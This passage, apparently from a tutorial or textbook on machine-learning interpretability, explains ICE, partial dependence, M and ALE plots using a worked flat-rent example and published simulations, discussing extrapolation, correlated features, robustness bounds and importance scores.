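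In the wine model, the PD curve rises steadily with pH. For many wines with little alcohol, the individual curves first fall and then rise. The rising stretch has no dots, which mark the wines' actual pH values. Goldstein and colleagues attribute the rise to the trend among stronger wines, which the network probably carried over to weaker ones. Without the dots, a winemaker might conclude that a high pH improves weak wines.

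The dots also show which points on the flats' ICE curves come from real flats. The one-room curve has dots at 10 and 20 square metres, the two-room curve at 30 and 40, and the three-room curve at 50 and 60. The three curves have 18 grid points in total, and 12 of these match no real flat. The rival model that looks up the rent by area alone has a single ICE curve, which runs through the same six dots.

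Each dot marks only one case, so a stretch of a curve without dots may still be realistic if similar cases have dots nearby on other curves. With many features, an analyst cannot easily tell which curves belong to similar cases. The dots are a good warning sign, but the curves can still include predictions for what the scikit-learn guide calls "absurd data points".

### Crowded plots and hidden partners

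With thousands of cases, the curves merge into a solid block. Analysts usually make the lines transparent or draw a random sample of them. *SpICE* (2023), a paper on explaining models of spatial data, describes a software package that draws only ten curves, chosen at the deciles of the observed outcome. The paper calls the result oversimplified. Ten curves can easily miss a small group whose predictions move in the opposite direction. Drawing the PD curve on top also helps, because the average is hard to see in a dense plot.

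Another approach is to summarize the curves with numbers. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) computes the standard deviation of each curve along the feature's range, then reports the mean and spread of these values across cases. In the simulation with the cancelling slopes, slopes of 5 and −5 both give a standard deviation of about 2.9. The mean is also about 2.9, which correctly shows that X₂ is influential even though its PD curve is flat. But the spread is zero, as it would be if all cases reacted alike, because a standard deviation ignores the direction of the slope. These numbers can help rank features, but they can't replace looking at the curves.

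Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, object that ICE curves reveal hidden effects without explaining the structure behind them. In their example, Y depends on x₁²x₂(1 + x₃), and the ICE curves for x₁ are parabolas, some opening upwards and some downwards, that nearly cancel out when averaged. They argue that an analyst cannot tell from such a plot whether the model is additive or multiplicative. The plot does rule out an additive model, because that would make the curves parallel. But their criticism is fair when it comes to how the features combine, since neither x₂ nor x₃ appears in the plot.

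An ICE plot can vary only one feature at a time, because with two features each case would need its own surface, and the overlapping surfaces would be unreadable. An analyst can colour the curves by a second feature, but Herbinger and colleagues note that patterns become difficult to spot when the interactions are complex. Suppose the curves for X₁ rise when X₂ and X₃ have the same sign and fall when their signs differ. Colouring by X₂ or X₃ alone would mix rising and falling curves in both colours. The analyst would have to colour by the combination, and with 13 features there are 66 pairs to try for each feature studied. Several later methods automate this search by grouping curves of similar shape.

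## Correlated features and predictions where there are no data

To draw the PD curve for floor area, an analyst needs the predicted rents of a 60-square-metre flat with one room and a 10-square-metre flat with three rooms. The rent formula predicts 900 and 250 euros. The data contain no similar flats, so the analyst cannot check these predictions against them.

The formula's predictions look reasonable because it has only two terms and cannot bend much between the real flats and the imaginary ones. Most machine-learning models, including decision trees, are far more flexible.

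### Two trees that agree on every real flat

The small tree used earlier to compare the brute method with the shortcut splits first on area and then on rooms. Suppose a second tree splits on rooms first. It predicts 22.5 for any one-room flat and 137.5 for any three-room flat, and it splits only the two-room flats by area, into 60 below 35 square metres and 80 above. In tens of euros, the predictions are:

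| Flat | In the data? | Rent formula | Area-first tree | Rooms-first tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m², 1 room | yes | 15 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 60 m², 3 rooms | yes | 150 | 137.5 | 137.5 |
| 10 m², 3 rooms | no | 25 | 60 | 137.5 |
| 60 m², 1 room | no | 90 | 80 | 22.5 |

The trees give identical predictions for all six real flats, so no test on those flats could distinguish them. But the brute PD curve rises by 520 euros from small to large areas for the area-first tree, and by only 67 euros for the rooms-first tree. An analyst would conclude from the first curve that area matters a great deal and from the second that it hardly matters.

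*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) explains why trees behave like this. Each leaf covers a rectangular block of feature combinations and must contain some training cases. When two features rise together, the cases lie along a diagonal and leave two corners empty. A block that covers an empty corner must therefore extend horizontally or vertically far enough to include cases on the diagonal. The tree's prediction in that corner is an average of cases from one end of the diagonal, and the order of the splits determines which end.

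They demonstrated this with an outcome that depends only on x₁, plus a little noise, and a second feature x₂ that has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁ but no effect on the outcome. They trained random forests on 200 points and averaged the results of 100 repetitions. Near the data, the forests' predictions followed x₁. In the corners without data, the predictions also changed with x₂, so the PD and ICE curves overstated x₂'s influence.

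Neural networks went wrong in a different way. Their predictions varied more between training runs the further a point lay from the data, so the curve from any single network could be badly off in either direction. Linear models avoided this problem because their PD and ICE curves are straight lines with the fitted coefficient as the slope, however strongly the features are correlated. Misleading curves require both correlated features and a flexible model, but Hooker and Mentch point out that this combination is very common.

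Their paper mainly criticizes permutation importance, a score that measures how much worse a model's predictions become when an analyst shuffles one feature's values among the cases. Shuffling creates the same unrealistic inputs. In their example, a model that uses both sex and pregnancy would have to make predictions for pregnant men. When they increased the amount of data from 100 to 5,000 cases, the bias towards correlated features disappeared if the correlation was weak, but only shrank if it was strong. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, identify the same problem and propose importance measures that restrict the altered inputs, including one based on ALE plots.

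### Two simulations with a known answer

Apley tested PD curves on artificial data where the correct curves are known. In both simulations, 200 points lie close to the line x₂ = x₁. Each point starts at a random place on a segment of the line, and normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 then shifts both of its coordinates. The outcome is

Y = X₁ + X₂²,

so the correct curve is a straight line for X₁ and part of a parabola for X₂.

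In the first simulation the outcome had no noise, and the model was a tree with 100 leaves, roughly the number that performed best in cross-validation. At small values of each variable, the PD curve for X₁ was much too high and the one for X₂ was much too low. Apley traces both errors to the empty corners. At x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.9, for example, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.81 = 1.01. If the leaf that covers this point contains only cases near (0.9, 0.9), the tree predicts about 1.71. At the opposite corner, x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.2, the formula gives 0.94, but a leaf with only cases near (0.2, 0.2) predicts about 0.24. In both corners the prediction reflects the value of x₂ but not that of x₁. Averaging over such points therefore understates the effect of X₁ and overstates the effect of X₂.

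The second simulation adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the outcome and replaces the tree with a small neural network. Apley generated new data and refitted the network 50 times. In many runs, the PD curves were too inaccurate to be useful. The ALE curves, which add up small changes in the prediction measured near the data, were close to the truth every time.

In cross-validation the networks explained between 96.5 and 97.5 per cent of the variance in the outcome, close to the maximum of about 97.2 per cent that any model could be expected to explain given the noise. Good accuracy on held-out cases therefore does not show that the PD curve is reliable. Those cases lie along the same line as the training data, so accuracy on them does not test predictions in the corners.

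The additive formula doesn't explain the result either. PD curves recover additive functions exactly, so they would have been correct if the models had learned the formula everywhere. But the simulations use an extreme correlation, and they don't show how quickly the problem fades as the correlation weakens.

Apley also found that the PD and ALE curves disagreed on real data, 17,393 hours of bicycle rentals in Washington. The model was a neural network with 11 features, including the "feeling temperature", which takes humidity and wind into account. Its PD curve keeps rising past 40 degrees Celsius, which implies that people cycle most in extreme heat. The ALE curve peaks at about 26 degrees and then falls. The feeling temperature is closely tied to the air temperature and the month, but computing the PD value at 40 degrees means assigning that feeling temperature to every hour in the data,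 including freezing nights in January. Apley prefers the ALE curve because it agrees with common sense. This is weaker evidence than the simulations, since nobody knows the true curve, and a plot that contradicts common sense may still show correctly what the model does.

### M plots: realistic inputs, mixed-up effects

A natural remedy is to leave out the unrealistic inputs. Hooker and Mentch do this for ICE plots by drawing each curve as a solid line only where the feature's value is plausible given the case's other features. Finding those stretches requires the feature's conditional distribution, which Hooker and Mentch knew in their simulation but an analyst usually has to estimate. They warn against averaging only the solid stretches. In the example with six flats, that average would jump from one ICE curve to the next and pass through the predictions for the real flats.

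The result is an M plot, which shows the average prediction among cases that actually have, or nearly have, a given value of the feature:

M(x) = E[f(x, Z) | X = x].

An analyst estimates it by averaging the predictions for cases whose value lies in a small interval around x. The M stands for "marginal", which is confusing because the average uses the conditional distribution, and Apley notes that some software also calls PD plots marginal plots. For the flats, the two curves are as follows:

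| Area | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD curve | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| M curve | 15 | 30 | 60 | 80 | 125 | 150 |

The M curve uses only predictions for realistic flats, but it rises by 135 instead of 100 because it adds the effect of the extra rooms to the effect of area. Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias, and it also occurs in a regression of rent on area that leaves out rooms. Friedman rejected the M curve as a summary when he introduced partial dependence.

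In Apley's first simulation, the M curve for X₁ is

M(x₁) = x₁ + E[X₂² | X₁ = x₁] ≈ x₁ + x₁²,

because X₂ is nearly equal to X₁. The curve for X₂ is nearly x₂ + x₂² for the same reason. The two plots therefore look almost alike, though one feature has a linear effect and the other a quadratic one.

A feature can have a steep M curve even if the model never uses it. The rival model looks up the rent by area alone, so its PD curve for rooms is flat at 76.7. Its M curve still rises from 22.5 for one room to 70 for two and 137.5 for three, only because flats with more rooms are larger.

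In 2007 Hooker had proposed a way to keep the features apart without relying on the empty regions. It looks for a function g of the feature under study and a function h of all the others whose sum comes as close as possible to the model:

minimize ∫ [f(x, z) − g(x) − h(z)]² p(x, z) dx dz.

The weight p is the density of the data, so predictions for very rare kinds of flat have very little influence. The curve to plot is g, and h accounts for the effect of the other features. But p is hard to estimate when there are many features, and the analyst has to find g and the much more complicated h together. Apley adds that this requires solving a complex system of equations, whereas each PD or ALE curve can be computed separately.

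The method also requires the number of rooms to vary somewhat among flats of similar size. In the six flats, each area occurs only once, so g can reproduce all six rents with h equal to zero. Many other pairs of g and h fit the real flats equally well, so we can't choose between them from these data.

### Is the question about the model or about the world?

The rooms-first tree does predict 1,375 euros for a three-room flat of 10 square metres, and that prediction is as relevant as any other to someone who wants to know what the tree computes. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither way of filling in the other features is right in general, and that the choice depends on whether someone wants to understand a particular model or the relationships in the data.

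Their paper concerns Shapley values, the attributions that SHAP calculates, which involve the same choice as PD and M plots. Dividing a prediction among its features requires deciding what the model would predict if only some of them were known. The "interventional" approach fills in the unknown features independently of the known ones, as a PD curve does. The "observational" approach uses the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones, as an M plot does. Critics object that the first produces impossible inputs and the second gives credit to features the model doesn't use.

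Chen and colleagues illustrate the second objection with a linear model that predicts whether a person will die within five years, based on health-survey data from 25,535 people. The model uses age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Body mass index still gets a nonzero observational value, because it is correlated with the features in the model. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could reveal when a model relies indirectly on a sensitive characteristic that its developers deliberately left out, but they acknowledge that a simple correlation analysis could reveal it too.

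Chen and colleagues then compared the approaches on two practical tasks. In the first, loan applicants want to know what to change to lower their predicted risk of default. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value. They then replaced the values of up to ten features with the averages for those features, one at a time in ranked order. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking, because following the observational ranking meant changing some features that had little or no direct effect on the model's prediction.

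In the second task, a biologist wants to find the genes that determine how leukaemia cells respond to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking, because it gave some credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. But interventional values worked about as well when the lasso was replaced with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the observational calculations took six hours.

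The design of the test nearly guarantees the loan result. For a linear model, the interventional value of a feature is its coefficient times the feature's distance from the average, which is how much the prediction changes when the feature is set to its average. More importantly for PD curves, all the models in both tasks are linear (the logistic regression in log-odds), so they extrapolate along a straight line. The tests therefore do not show how to interpret the erratic predictions that a tree gives for unrealistic inputs.

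Suppose a letting website uses the rooms-first tree to suggest rents for whatever flat an owner enters. Eventually an owner will enter a 60-square-metre loft with one room, and the website will suggest 225 euros. The website's operator has good reason to query the model about such lofts, in order to find this fault before an owner does. But a city official who wants to know how rents rise with floor area can learn nothing from the same prediction, since an equally accurate tree predicts 800 euros for the loft.

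Even the operator should be careful with the PD average. At 10 square metres, a third of its weight falls on three-room flats of that size, which hardly any owner will enter. She would learn more from the individual ICE curves, which show the odd predictions and let her judge each one by how likely its input is. The argument for querying the model where there are no data is convincing for single predictions, but it doesn't make their average a good description of how the model treats its usual inputs.

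The two approaches agree when features are independent, so Chen and colleagues suggest re-expressing a model in terms of independent factors where possible. This can be hard. For the flats, replacing the number of rooms with the floor area per room lowers the correlation with area from 0.96 to 0.60, but the marginal average would then include a 10-square-metre flat with 20 square metres per room, which would have only half a room.

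### How far the curves can move

Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, derive limits on how much the curves can change when the data or the model changes. For the data, they measure the change by the total variation distance, d, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If no prediction is larger than B in absolute value, then at any value x

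change in PD(x) ≤ 2B × d(old and new marginal distributions of Z),

change in M(x) ≤ 2B × d(old and new conditional distributions of Z at x).

Suppose the model stays the same but the 60-square-metre flat turns out to have one room instead of three. The shares of one-, two- and three-room flats change from a third each to a half, a third and a sixth, so d is 1/6. With B = 150, the PD curve can move by at most 50. At 60 square metres it falls by 10, from 120 to 110. The conditional distribution at that area changes completely because it is based on this flat alone, so d is 1 and the M curve can move by at most 300. It falls by 60, from 150 to 90.

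The limits describe the worst case and can be far from what happens in practice, but the comparison between the two curves also held in experiments. Baniecki and colleagues perturbed two real data sets and one synthetic one, then recomputed the curves of neural networks trained on the original data. On average, the PD values changed less than the M values. An average over all cases is more stable than one over a few neighbours, even when it includes unrealistic inputs.

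For ALE curves the limit is

change in ALE(x) ≤ 2L × (x − lowest x) × (largest d between old and new conditional distributions),

where L is the steepest rate at which the model's predictions can change. The limit grows from left to right because an ALE curve is a running sum, so errors can accumulate along the way. It requires a finite L. A tree's predictions jump at each split, so the result offers no guarantee for trees.

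When the model changes and the data stay the same, a PD curve can move by at most the largest difference between the old and new predictions for any input. The limit for an M curve is the same, except that it only includes inputs within the domain of the data. For an ALE curve, the limit depends on the largest difference between the slopes of the two models, multiplied by the distance from the lowest value of x. The two trees in the flats example agree on all six real flats, so their M curves are identical. But their predictions for unrealistic flats differ by up to 77.5, and their PD curves are 26 apart for small areas and 19 apart for large ones. Someone who controls a model can deliberately alter it so that its curves mislead.

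Stability is not always desirable, though. Baniecki and colleagues added random noise to the weights of neural networks for six data sets, one layer after another, and repeated the procedure 20 times. The PD and M curves changed considerably, but in many cases the ALE curves changed far less. Baniecki and colleagues count this as a failure, because the noise had changed the models a great deal and an explanation should reflect the model it describes. They caution that all the networks came from a single benchmark collection and that their numerical estimates of conditional distributions and effects are prone to error.

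## ALE plots: adding up small changes measured near the data

An accumulated local effects (ALE) curve is meant to avoid both the unrealistic inputs of a PD plot and the mixed-up effects of an M plot. It averages small changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. For a model whose predictions vary smoothly, Apley defines it as

ALE(x) = ∫ E[f′(t, Z) | X = t] dt − c,

where the integral runs from the lowest value of the feature up to x, and f′ is the slope of f with respect to that feature.

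In the formula, the slope f′ is the rate at which the prediction for a case with feature value t would change if that value moved slightly. The expectation averages these slopes over the conditional distribution of Z, so it includes only cases that have the value t. The integral adds up the average slopes from left to right, and the constant c shifts the curve so that its mean over the data is zero.

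Because trees have no useful slope, Apley's general definition uses the change in prediction across short intervals instead and takes the limit as the intervals shrink. If the model has a finite number of jumps along the feature, this limit is the integral of the slopes plus the sum of the average jumps. A single tree has only the jumps, so its ALE curve is a step function.

### The estimator on six flats

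With real data the analyst keeps the intervals short but finite. Write eₖ for the upper edge of interval k and zᵢ, as before, for the other features of case i. The estimate takes five steps:

1. Cut the feature's range into K intervals at its quantiles, so that each contains about the same number of cases.
2. For each case, predict twice, once with the feature set to the lower edge of the case's interval and once with it set to the upper edge. Subtract the first prediction from the second, which gives f(eₖ, zᵢ) − f(eₖ₋₁, zᵢ).
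3. Average these changes within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.
5. Subtract the mean of the running total over all cases.

For the floor area of the six flats, the edges 1, 2, 4 and 6 put two flats in each interval. The 50-square-metre flat, for example, has three rooms and lies between 40 and 60 square metres. The model predicts 100 for a three-room flat at the lower edge and 150 at the upper edge, so the change is 50. In tens of euros, the full calculation is:

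| Interval of area | Rooms of the flats in it | Average change | Running total | PD rise since area 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 and 1 | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 and 2 | 40 | 55 | 60 |
| 4 to 6 | 3 and 3 | 50 | 105 | 100 |

The curve starts at 0 and passes through 15, 55 and 105. To centre it, Apley gives each flat the running total at the upper edge of its interval, then subtracts the average of those totals from the curve. Two flats get 15, two get 55 and two get 105, so the average is 58.3 and the centred curve runs through −58.3, −43.3, −3.3 and 46.7. With only three intervals this rounding matters, because reading each flat's total off a straight line between the edges would give an average of 48.3 instead. The choice only shifts the whole curve up or down. To show the vertical axis in euros of rent, an analyst can add back the mean prediction for the six flats, which is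 76.7.

Two of the altered flats, 20 square metres with two rooms and 40 square metres with three, are not in the data. ALE therefore still extrapolates a little, but it never changes a flat by more than the width of its interval, so it does not use a prediction for a 10-square-metre flat with three rooms.

The two trees that agree on all six real flats have PD curves for area that rise by 520 and 67 euros, but their ALE curves are identical with the edges used above. This is because both trees predict the same changes within each interval: none from 10 to 20 square metres for one-room flats, an increase of 200 euros from 20 to 40 for two-room flats, and none from 40 to 60 for three-room flats.

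ALE does not always remove the disagreement. With an edge at every room count, the ALE curve for rooms rises by about 760 euros for the area-first tree and 1,050 for the rooms-first tree. The curves differ because the calculation has to take a room away from the 40-square-metre flat, and the trees make different predictions for the resulting flat. The gap of about 290 euros is still less than half the 675-euro gap between the trees' PD curves for rooms.

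### Why the other features drop out

Suppose the model is additive in the feature, so that f = g(x) + h(Z). For any case in interval k,

f(eₖ, zᵢ) − f(eₖ₋₁, zᵢ) = g(eₖ) + h(zᵢ) − g(eₖ₋₁) − h(zᵢ) = g(eₖ) − g(eₖ₋₁).

The term h(zᵢ) cancels because both predictions concern the same case. Every case in the interval therefore has the same change, which is also the average change. When the analyst adds up the intervals, the intermediate values of g cancel, leaving g(eₖ) − g(e₀). The ALE curve therefore equals g at every edge, apart from a constant. The proof does not assume that x and Z are independent, and h can be any function.

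For the additive model 10 × area + 5 × rooms, the running totals are 10, 30 and 50, exactly 10 for every ten square metres. The M plot compares small flats with larger ones that also have more rooms, whereas ALE compares each flat with itself at another size. Apley likens this to paired comparisons in experiments, where each subject receives both treatments so differences between subjects cannot affect the result.

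A feature that the model does not use has a flat ALE curve, because changing that feature never changes the prediction. The rival model that predicts rent from area alone therefore has a flat ALE curve for rooms, whereas its M curve rises steeply.

If the feature interacts with others, the cancellation is incomplete. In the rent model the slope itself depends on the number of rooms, and the typical number of rooms depends on the area. ALE uses a slope of 15 for small flats, 20 for medium ones and 25 for large ones, so the curve bends upwards although the model is a straight line in area for any fixed number of rooms. The PD curve is straight. More generally, if f = g(x) × h(Z), the slope of the ALE curve is

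g′(x) × E[h(Z) | X = x].

It is proportional to g′(x) only when the last factor is constant, for example when x and Z are independent. On the 18 flats that pair every area with every room count, the ALE curve is the same straight line as the PD curve. In a multiplicative model, PD recovers the shape of g even when the features are correlated, provided the model extrapolates correctly.

### What the height of the curve means

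The ALE curve for area rises by 1,050 euros from left to right, but no flat's rent would rise by that amount. The flats' ICE curves rise by 750, 1,000 or 1,250 euros over the same range, depending on the number of rooms. The 1,050 euros is the sum of 150 from the one-room flats, 400 from the two-room flats and 500 from the three-room flats. It also differs from the 1,350-euro difference between the smallest and largest real flats.

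An ALE curve is most reliable when read over short distances. Between 40 and 60 square metres it rises by 500 euros, which is how much the model's prediction increases across that range for the flats found there. Distant points on the curve describe different groups of cases. The difference between them applies to a single case only if the feature doesn't interact with others, and Apley adds that even then the effect may hold only for combinations of features within the range of the data.

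### Too few intervals, or too many

With a single interval, the analyst moves every case from the lowest value of the feature to the highest. The average change is then

(1/N) × Σ [f(highest x, zᵢ) − f(lowest x, zᵢ)],

which is the total rise of the PD curve. All the extrapolation returns. For the two trees, ALE with one interval gives rises of 520 and 67 euros again. Wide intervals therefore make ALE more like partial dependence. They also hide detail, since a prediction that rises and falls back within one interval shows no change.

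Very narrow intervals contain few cases, so each average is noisy. For example, the area-first tree's prediction jumps at 35 square metres by 575 euros for one-room flats, 200 for two-room flats and 775 for three-room flats. If the interval around 35 contains only one flat, the size of the step depends on how many rooms that flat has. The running total carries any error in this step to every point further right.

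Apley used 100 intervals for the bicycle-rental data, with about 174 hours in each, and advises using many more than five in practice. No single K is best, so it makes sense to draw the curve with several values and trust only the patterns that persist. Quantile edges ensure enough cases in each interval, but if a feature has a long tail, the last interval can be very wide, and ALE then extrapolates most where the data are thinnest. Later methods choose the widths from the data.

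### Second-order ALE: the effect left over for a pair

For two features, Apley measures how much the effect of one changes when the other changes. Take the step from 10 to 20 square metres and from one room to two. In tens of euros, the extra area adds 40 − 20 = 20 to a two-room flat and 30 − 15 = 15 to a one-room flat. The difference between these differences is

(40 − 20) − (30 − 15) = 5.

The estimator divides the two features' ranges into a grid of rectangular cells and computes this quantity for every case, using the corners of the cell that contains it. It then averages the results within each cell and adds up the averages, starting from the lower left corner of the grid. The resulting surface still contains the effects of each feature alone, so the estimator computes the surface's own ALE curve for each feature and subtracts both. Finally, it shifts the surface to a mean of zero.

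What remains is pure interaction. On the 18 flats, with an edge at every area and room count, the surface is

5 × (area − 3.5) × (rooms − 2).

At 10 square metres and one room the surface equals 12.5, or 125 euros, and at 60 square metres and three rooms it has the same value. The surface shows only how far the prediction differs from the sum of the mean prediction and the two separate effects, so flats with equal values can have very different rents. Of these two, the first is the cheapest of all 18 flats and the second the most expensive. For the smallest flat, the mean prediction of 70, the area effect of −50 and the room effect of −17.5 add up to 2.5. Adding the interaction of 12.5 gives 15, which is the model's prediction of 150 euros.

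A PD surface is easier to read, because it contains the separate effects as well as the interaction. An analyst can draw a comparable ALE plot by adding the mean and the two main-effect curves to the second-order surface. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, by Jingyu Zhu and Apley, uses this sum as the approximate joint effect of two features. It also suggests a check on whether pairs are enough. Add the mean, all the single-feature curves and all the pairwise surfaces, subtract the sum from the model's predictions, and compute

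R² = 1 − (variance of the remainder) / (variance of the predictions).

A value near 1 means that interactions among three or more features hardly matter, but if it is much lower, no set of one- and two-feature ALE plots can fully describe the model.

When features are correlated, many cells contain no cases. A grid with a cell for every area and room count would have 18 cells, and the six original flats would occupy six of them. The running total still needs values for the other 12. Apley's R package, ALEPlot, gives each empty cell a weighted average of the values in the nearest occupied cells, and can cover the empty cells with black rectangles on the plot. Apley shows that values assigned to empty cells outside the region spanned by the data don't affect the surface inside it. If an empty cell is in the middle of the data, its assigned value does affect the surface, so a reader should treat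 the surrounding area with caution.

### Putting categories in order

ALE needs neighbouring values, but categories such as heating types have no natural order. The calculation works with any order, but a bad one brings back unrealistic inputs. Suppose small flats mostly have electric heaters, medium ones gas, and large ones district heating. Alphabetical order would put district heating next to electric, so the model would have to make predictions for large flats with electric heaters and small flats with district heating.

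Apley orders the categories by how similar their cases are in the other features. For every pair of categories, the method compares the distributions of each remaining feature and adds up the differences to get a distance between the two categories. For numeric features, the difference is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Multidimensional scaling, a technique that arranges items so that dissimilar ones lie far apart, then uses these distances to place the categories along a line. In the heating example, the order would be electric, gas, district heating, or the reverse.

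When the categories differ in several unrelated ways, no single order can keep every similar pair together. If the model is additive in the feature, the curve has the right heights in any order. But if heating interacts with floor area, a different order can change the apparent effect of a category, so analysts should avoid comparing categories far apart on the axis.

### The cost in model calls

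An ALE curve needs two predictions per case, one at each edge of the case's interval, so n cases need 2n predictions regardless of the number of intervals. A PD curve with K grid points needs K predictions per case. For a pair of features, ALE needs four predictions per case, one at each corner of the case's cell, while PD needs K² per case with K grid points per feature.

| | One feature | Two features |
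|---|---|---|
| ALE | 2n | 4n |
| PD | K × n | K² × n |
| Ratio at K = 50 | 25 | 625 |

On the bicycle data, with K = 100, each ALE plot took less than a second on Apley's laptop, including those for pairs of features. The PD plots took about 5 seconds for one feature and about 8 minutes for a pair. The gap also widens with more data if the analyst uses finer intervals. When the number of intervals or cells grows in proportion to n, the computation grows in proportion to n for ALE and n² for PD.

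For a single feature, this advantage matters less in practice, because a random sample of cases is often enough for a PD curve and the extra predictions also supply the ICE curves. ALE saves substantial computing time for surfaces and for models that take a long time to run.

The count also assumes that the analyst can alter many cases at once without one affecting another. This is true for a table of flats but not for a graph neural network, a model of a network in which the prediction for each node also depends on its neighbours. Kaczyńska, Sienkiewicz and Ślęzak (2025), in *Accumulated Local Effects and Graph Neural Networks for link prediction*, computed ALE curves for models that predict links between nodes, such as citations between research papers. Altering all the nodes in an interval together was fast, but the altered nodes could affect each other's predictions. Altering them one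 at a time avoided this and gave more stable curves, especially with few nodes, but took much longer. The curves from the two procedures did not differ significantly, so the fast one may be good enough for most purposes.

### When two correlated features multiply

PD and ALE plots can differ greatly even if the model extrapolates perfectly. Apley's example is f = x₁ × x₂, where both features follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and have correlation ρ.

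The PD curve for x₁ is x₁ × E[X₂]. Since X₂ averages zero, the curve is zero everywhere.

For ALE, the slope of f with respect to x₁ is x₂. Among cases with X₁ = t, the average of X₂ is ρt. Adding up these average slopes gives

∫ ρt dt = ρx₁²/2 + constant.

The average of X₁² is 1, so centring the curve gives

ALE(x₁) = ρ(x₁² − 1)/2.

An early version of Apley's paper gives the ALE curve as ρ(x₁² − 1), which is twice the correct value. The August 2019 version includes the missing factor of one half. The wrong formula is the centred M curve, because the average prediction among cases with X₁ = x₁ is x₁ × ρx₁ = ρx₁². As x₁ rises, x₂ tends to rise with it, and each accounts for half of the change in that average, but ALE counts only the half due to x₁.

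With ρ = 0.9, the ALE curve is a parabola that falls from 1.35 at x₁ = −2 to −0.45 at zero and rises back to 1.35 at x₁ = 2. The PD curve is a horizontal line. Both are correct by their own definitions, and people disagree about which describes the model better.

One objection to the parabola is that the model contains no squared term. For any fixed x₂, the prediction is a straight line in x₁, so every ICE curve is straight even though the ALE curve bends. The ALE curve also bends for an ordinary linear regression with a product term if the features are correlated, so the plot does not show the regression's coefficients directly. The curve depends on both the model and the data. If the same model is applied to data with ρ = −0.9, the parabola turns upside down, while the PD curve stays at zero.

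However, the horizontal line is wrong for almost every case. Among cases with x₁ = 2 and ρ = 0.9, x₂ averages 1.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.44. Fewer than one in 10,000 has a negative x₂, so a small increase in x₁ raises the prediction for practically all of them. Near x₁ = −2, the same increase lowers the prediction for practically all cases. The PD curve shows no effect at either point because it also averages over combinations that hardly ever occur, such as x₁ = 2 with x₂ near −2. Apley argues that a local effect that is negative on the left and positive on the right is characteristic of a quadratic relationship, so the parabola may be more revealing than the horizontal line.

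Apley does not press the point, though, and calls the debate largely academic. With such a strong interaction, it is unclear whether either feature has a meaningful effect of its own, and an analyst has to look at the pair. The second-order ALE surface is

x₁x₂ − ρ(x₁² + x₂²)/2.

Adding the two ALE curves and the mean prediction, ρ, gives x₁x₂ exactly. The PD surface is already x₁x₂. The methods divide the same function into different parts, and an analyst who looks at all the parts loses no information.

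But many analysts draw only the single-feature curves, so the choice matters to them. ALE is better for seeing what a small change would do to cases like those in the data, while PD is better for seeing the form of the model's equation, if the analyst has reason to trust its extrapolation. The six flats are a milder example. PD shows the straight line in the formula, and ALE shows that an extra square metre adds more to the rents of large flats, which have more rooms. When features are independent, ρ is zero, both curves are flat, and only the surface shows that x₁ matters.

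### Other ways to measure the local change

The standard estimator moves each case to the edges of its interval, which can be some distance away. If the model is differentiable, as most neural networks are, an analyst can instead compute its exact slope at each case, average the slopes within each interval and multiply by the interval's width. This follows the definition directly and doesn't require altering any inputs. The method fails for a tree, because the curve would be flat.

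*Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models* (2025) proposes a method called A2D2E, which needs only the model's predictions at points close to each case. It places a small cube with sides of length δ around each case and computes the model's predictions at the corners, where every feature is either δ/2 above or δ/2 below its actual value. A linear regression on these predictions gives a slope for each feature. The corners are chosen using the theory of D-optimal designs, which places measurements so as to estimate the regression coefficients as precisely as possible. The method then continues like ALE. It averages the slopes within each interval, multiplies each average by the interval's width, adds up the results and centres them.

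For the flats, A2D2E gives slopes of 15, 20 and 25, so its running totals are the same 15, 55 and 105. If δ is small, it doesn't need the model's prediction for a 20-square-metre flat with two rooms. With p features, a corner is (δ/2) × √p from the case, while ALE can move a case by up to the full width w of its interval. A2D2E therefore stays closer to the data whenever δ < 2w/√p.

The drawback is the number of corners, which doubles with each additional feature. Two features need four predictions per case, and the 11 features of the bicycle model would need 2,048. These predictions serve all 11 curves, but ordinary ALE needs only 22 per case to produce the same number of curves. δ is also hard to choose for tree models. A small cube seldom contains a split, so most slopes would be zero and a few very large, whereas a large cube extends beyond the data again.

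### From a curve to an importance score

Analysts often want a single number for each feature so they can rank the features. Zhu and Apley measure the importance of a feature's main effect by the variance of its ALE curve over the data. A flat curve scores zero. If the model is additive in the feature, the score is the variance of the feature's own term, g(x), however strongly the feature is correlated with others.

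In a linear model, β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + β₃X₃ with features of variance 1, the ALE score of each feature is its squared coefficient. Zhu and Apley compare this with importance scores that use the conditional distribution. One such score permutes a feature only among similar cases. For two features with correlation ρ, it shrinks in proportion to 1 − ρ², so at ρ = 0.9 each feature keeps 19 per cent of the importance it would have without the correlation. Shapley values based on the conditional distribution can be nonzero even for a feature the model ignores. With β₂ = 0 and ρ = 0.9, the model ignores X₂, yet its average squared Shapley value is about half that of X₁. The versions of these scores that use the marginal distribution are correct in this example, but only because a linear model extrapolates without error.

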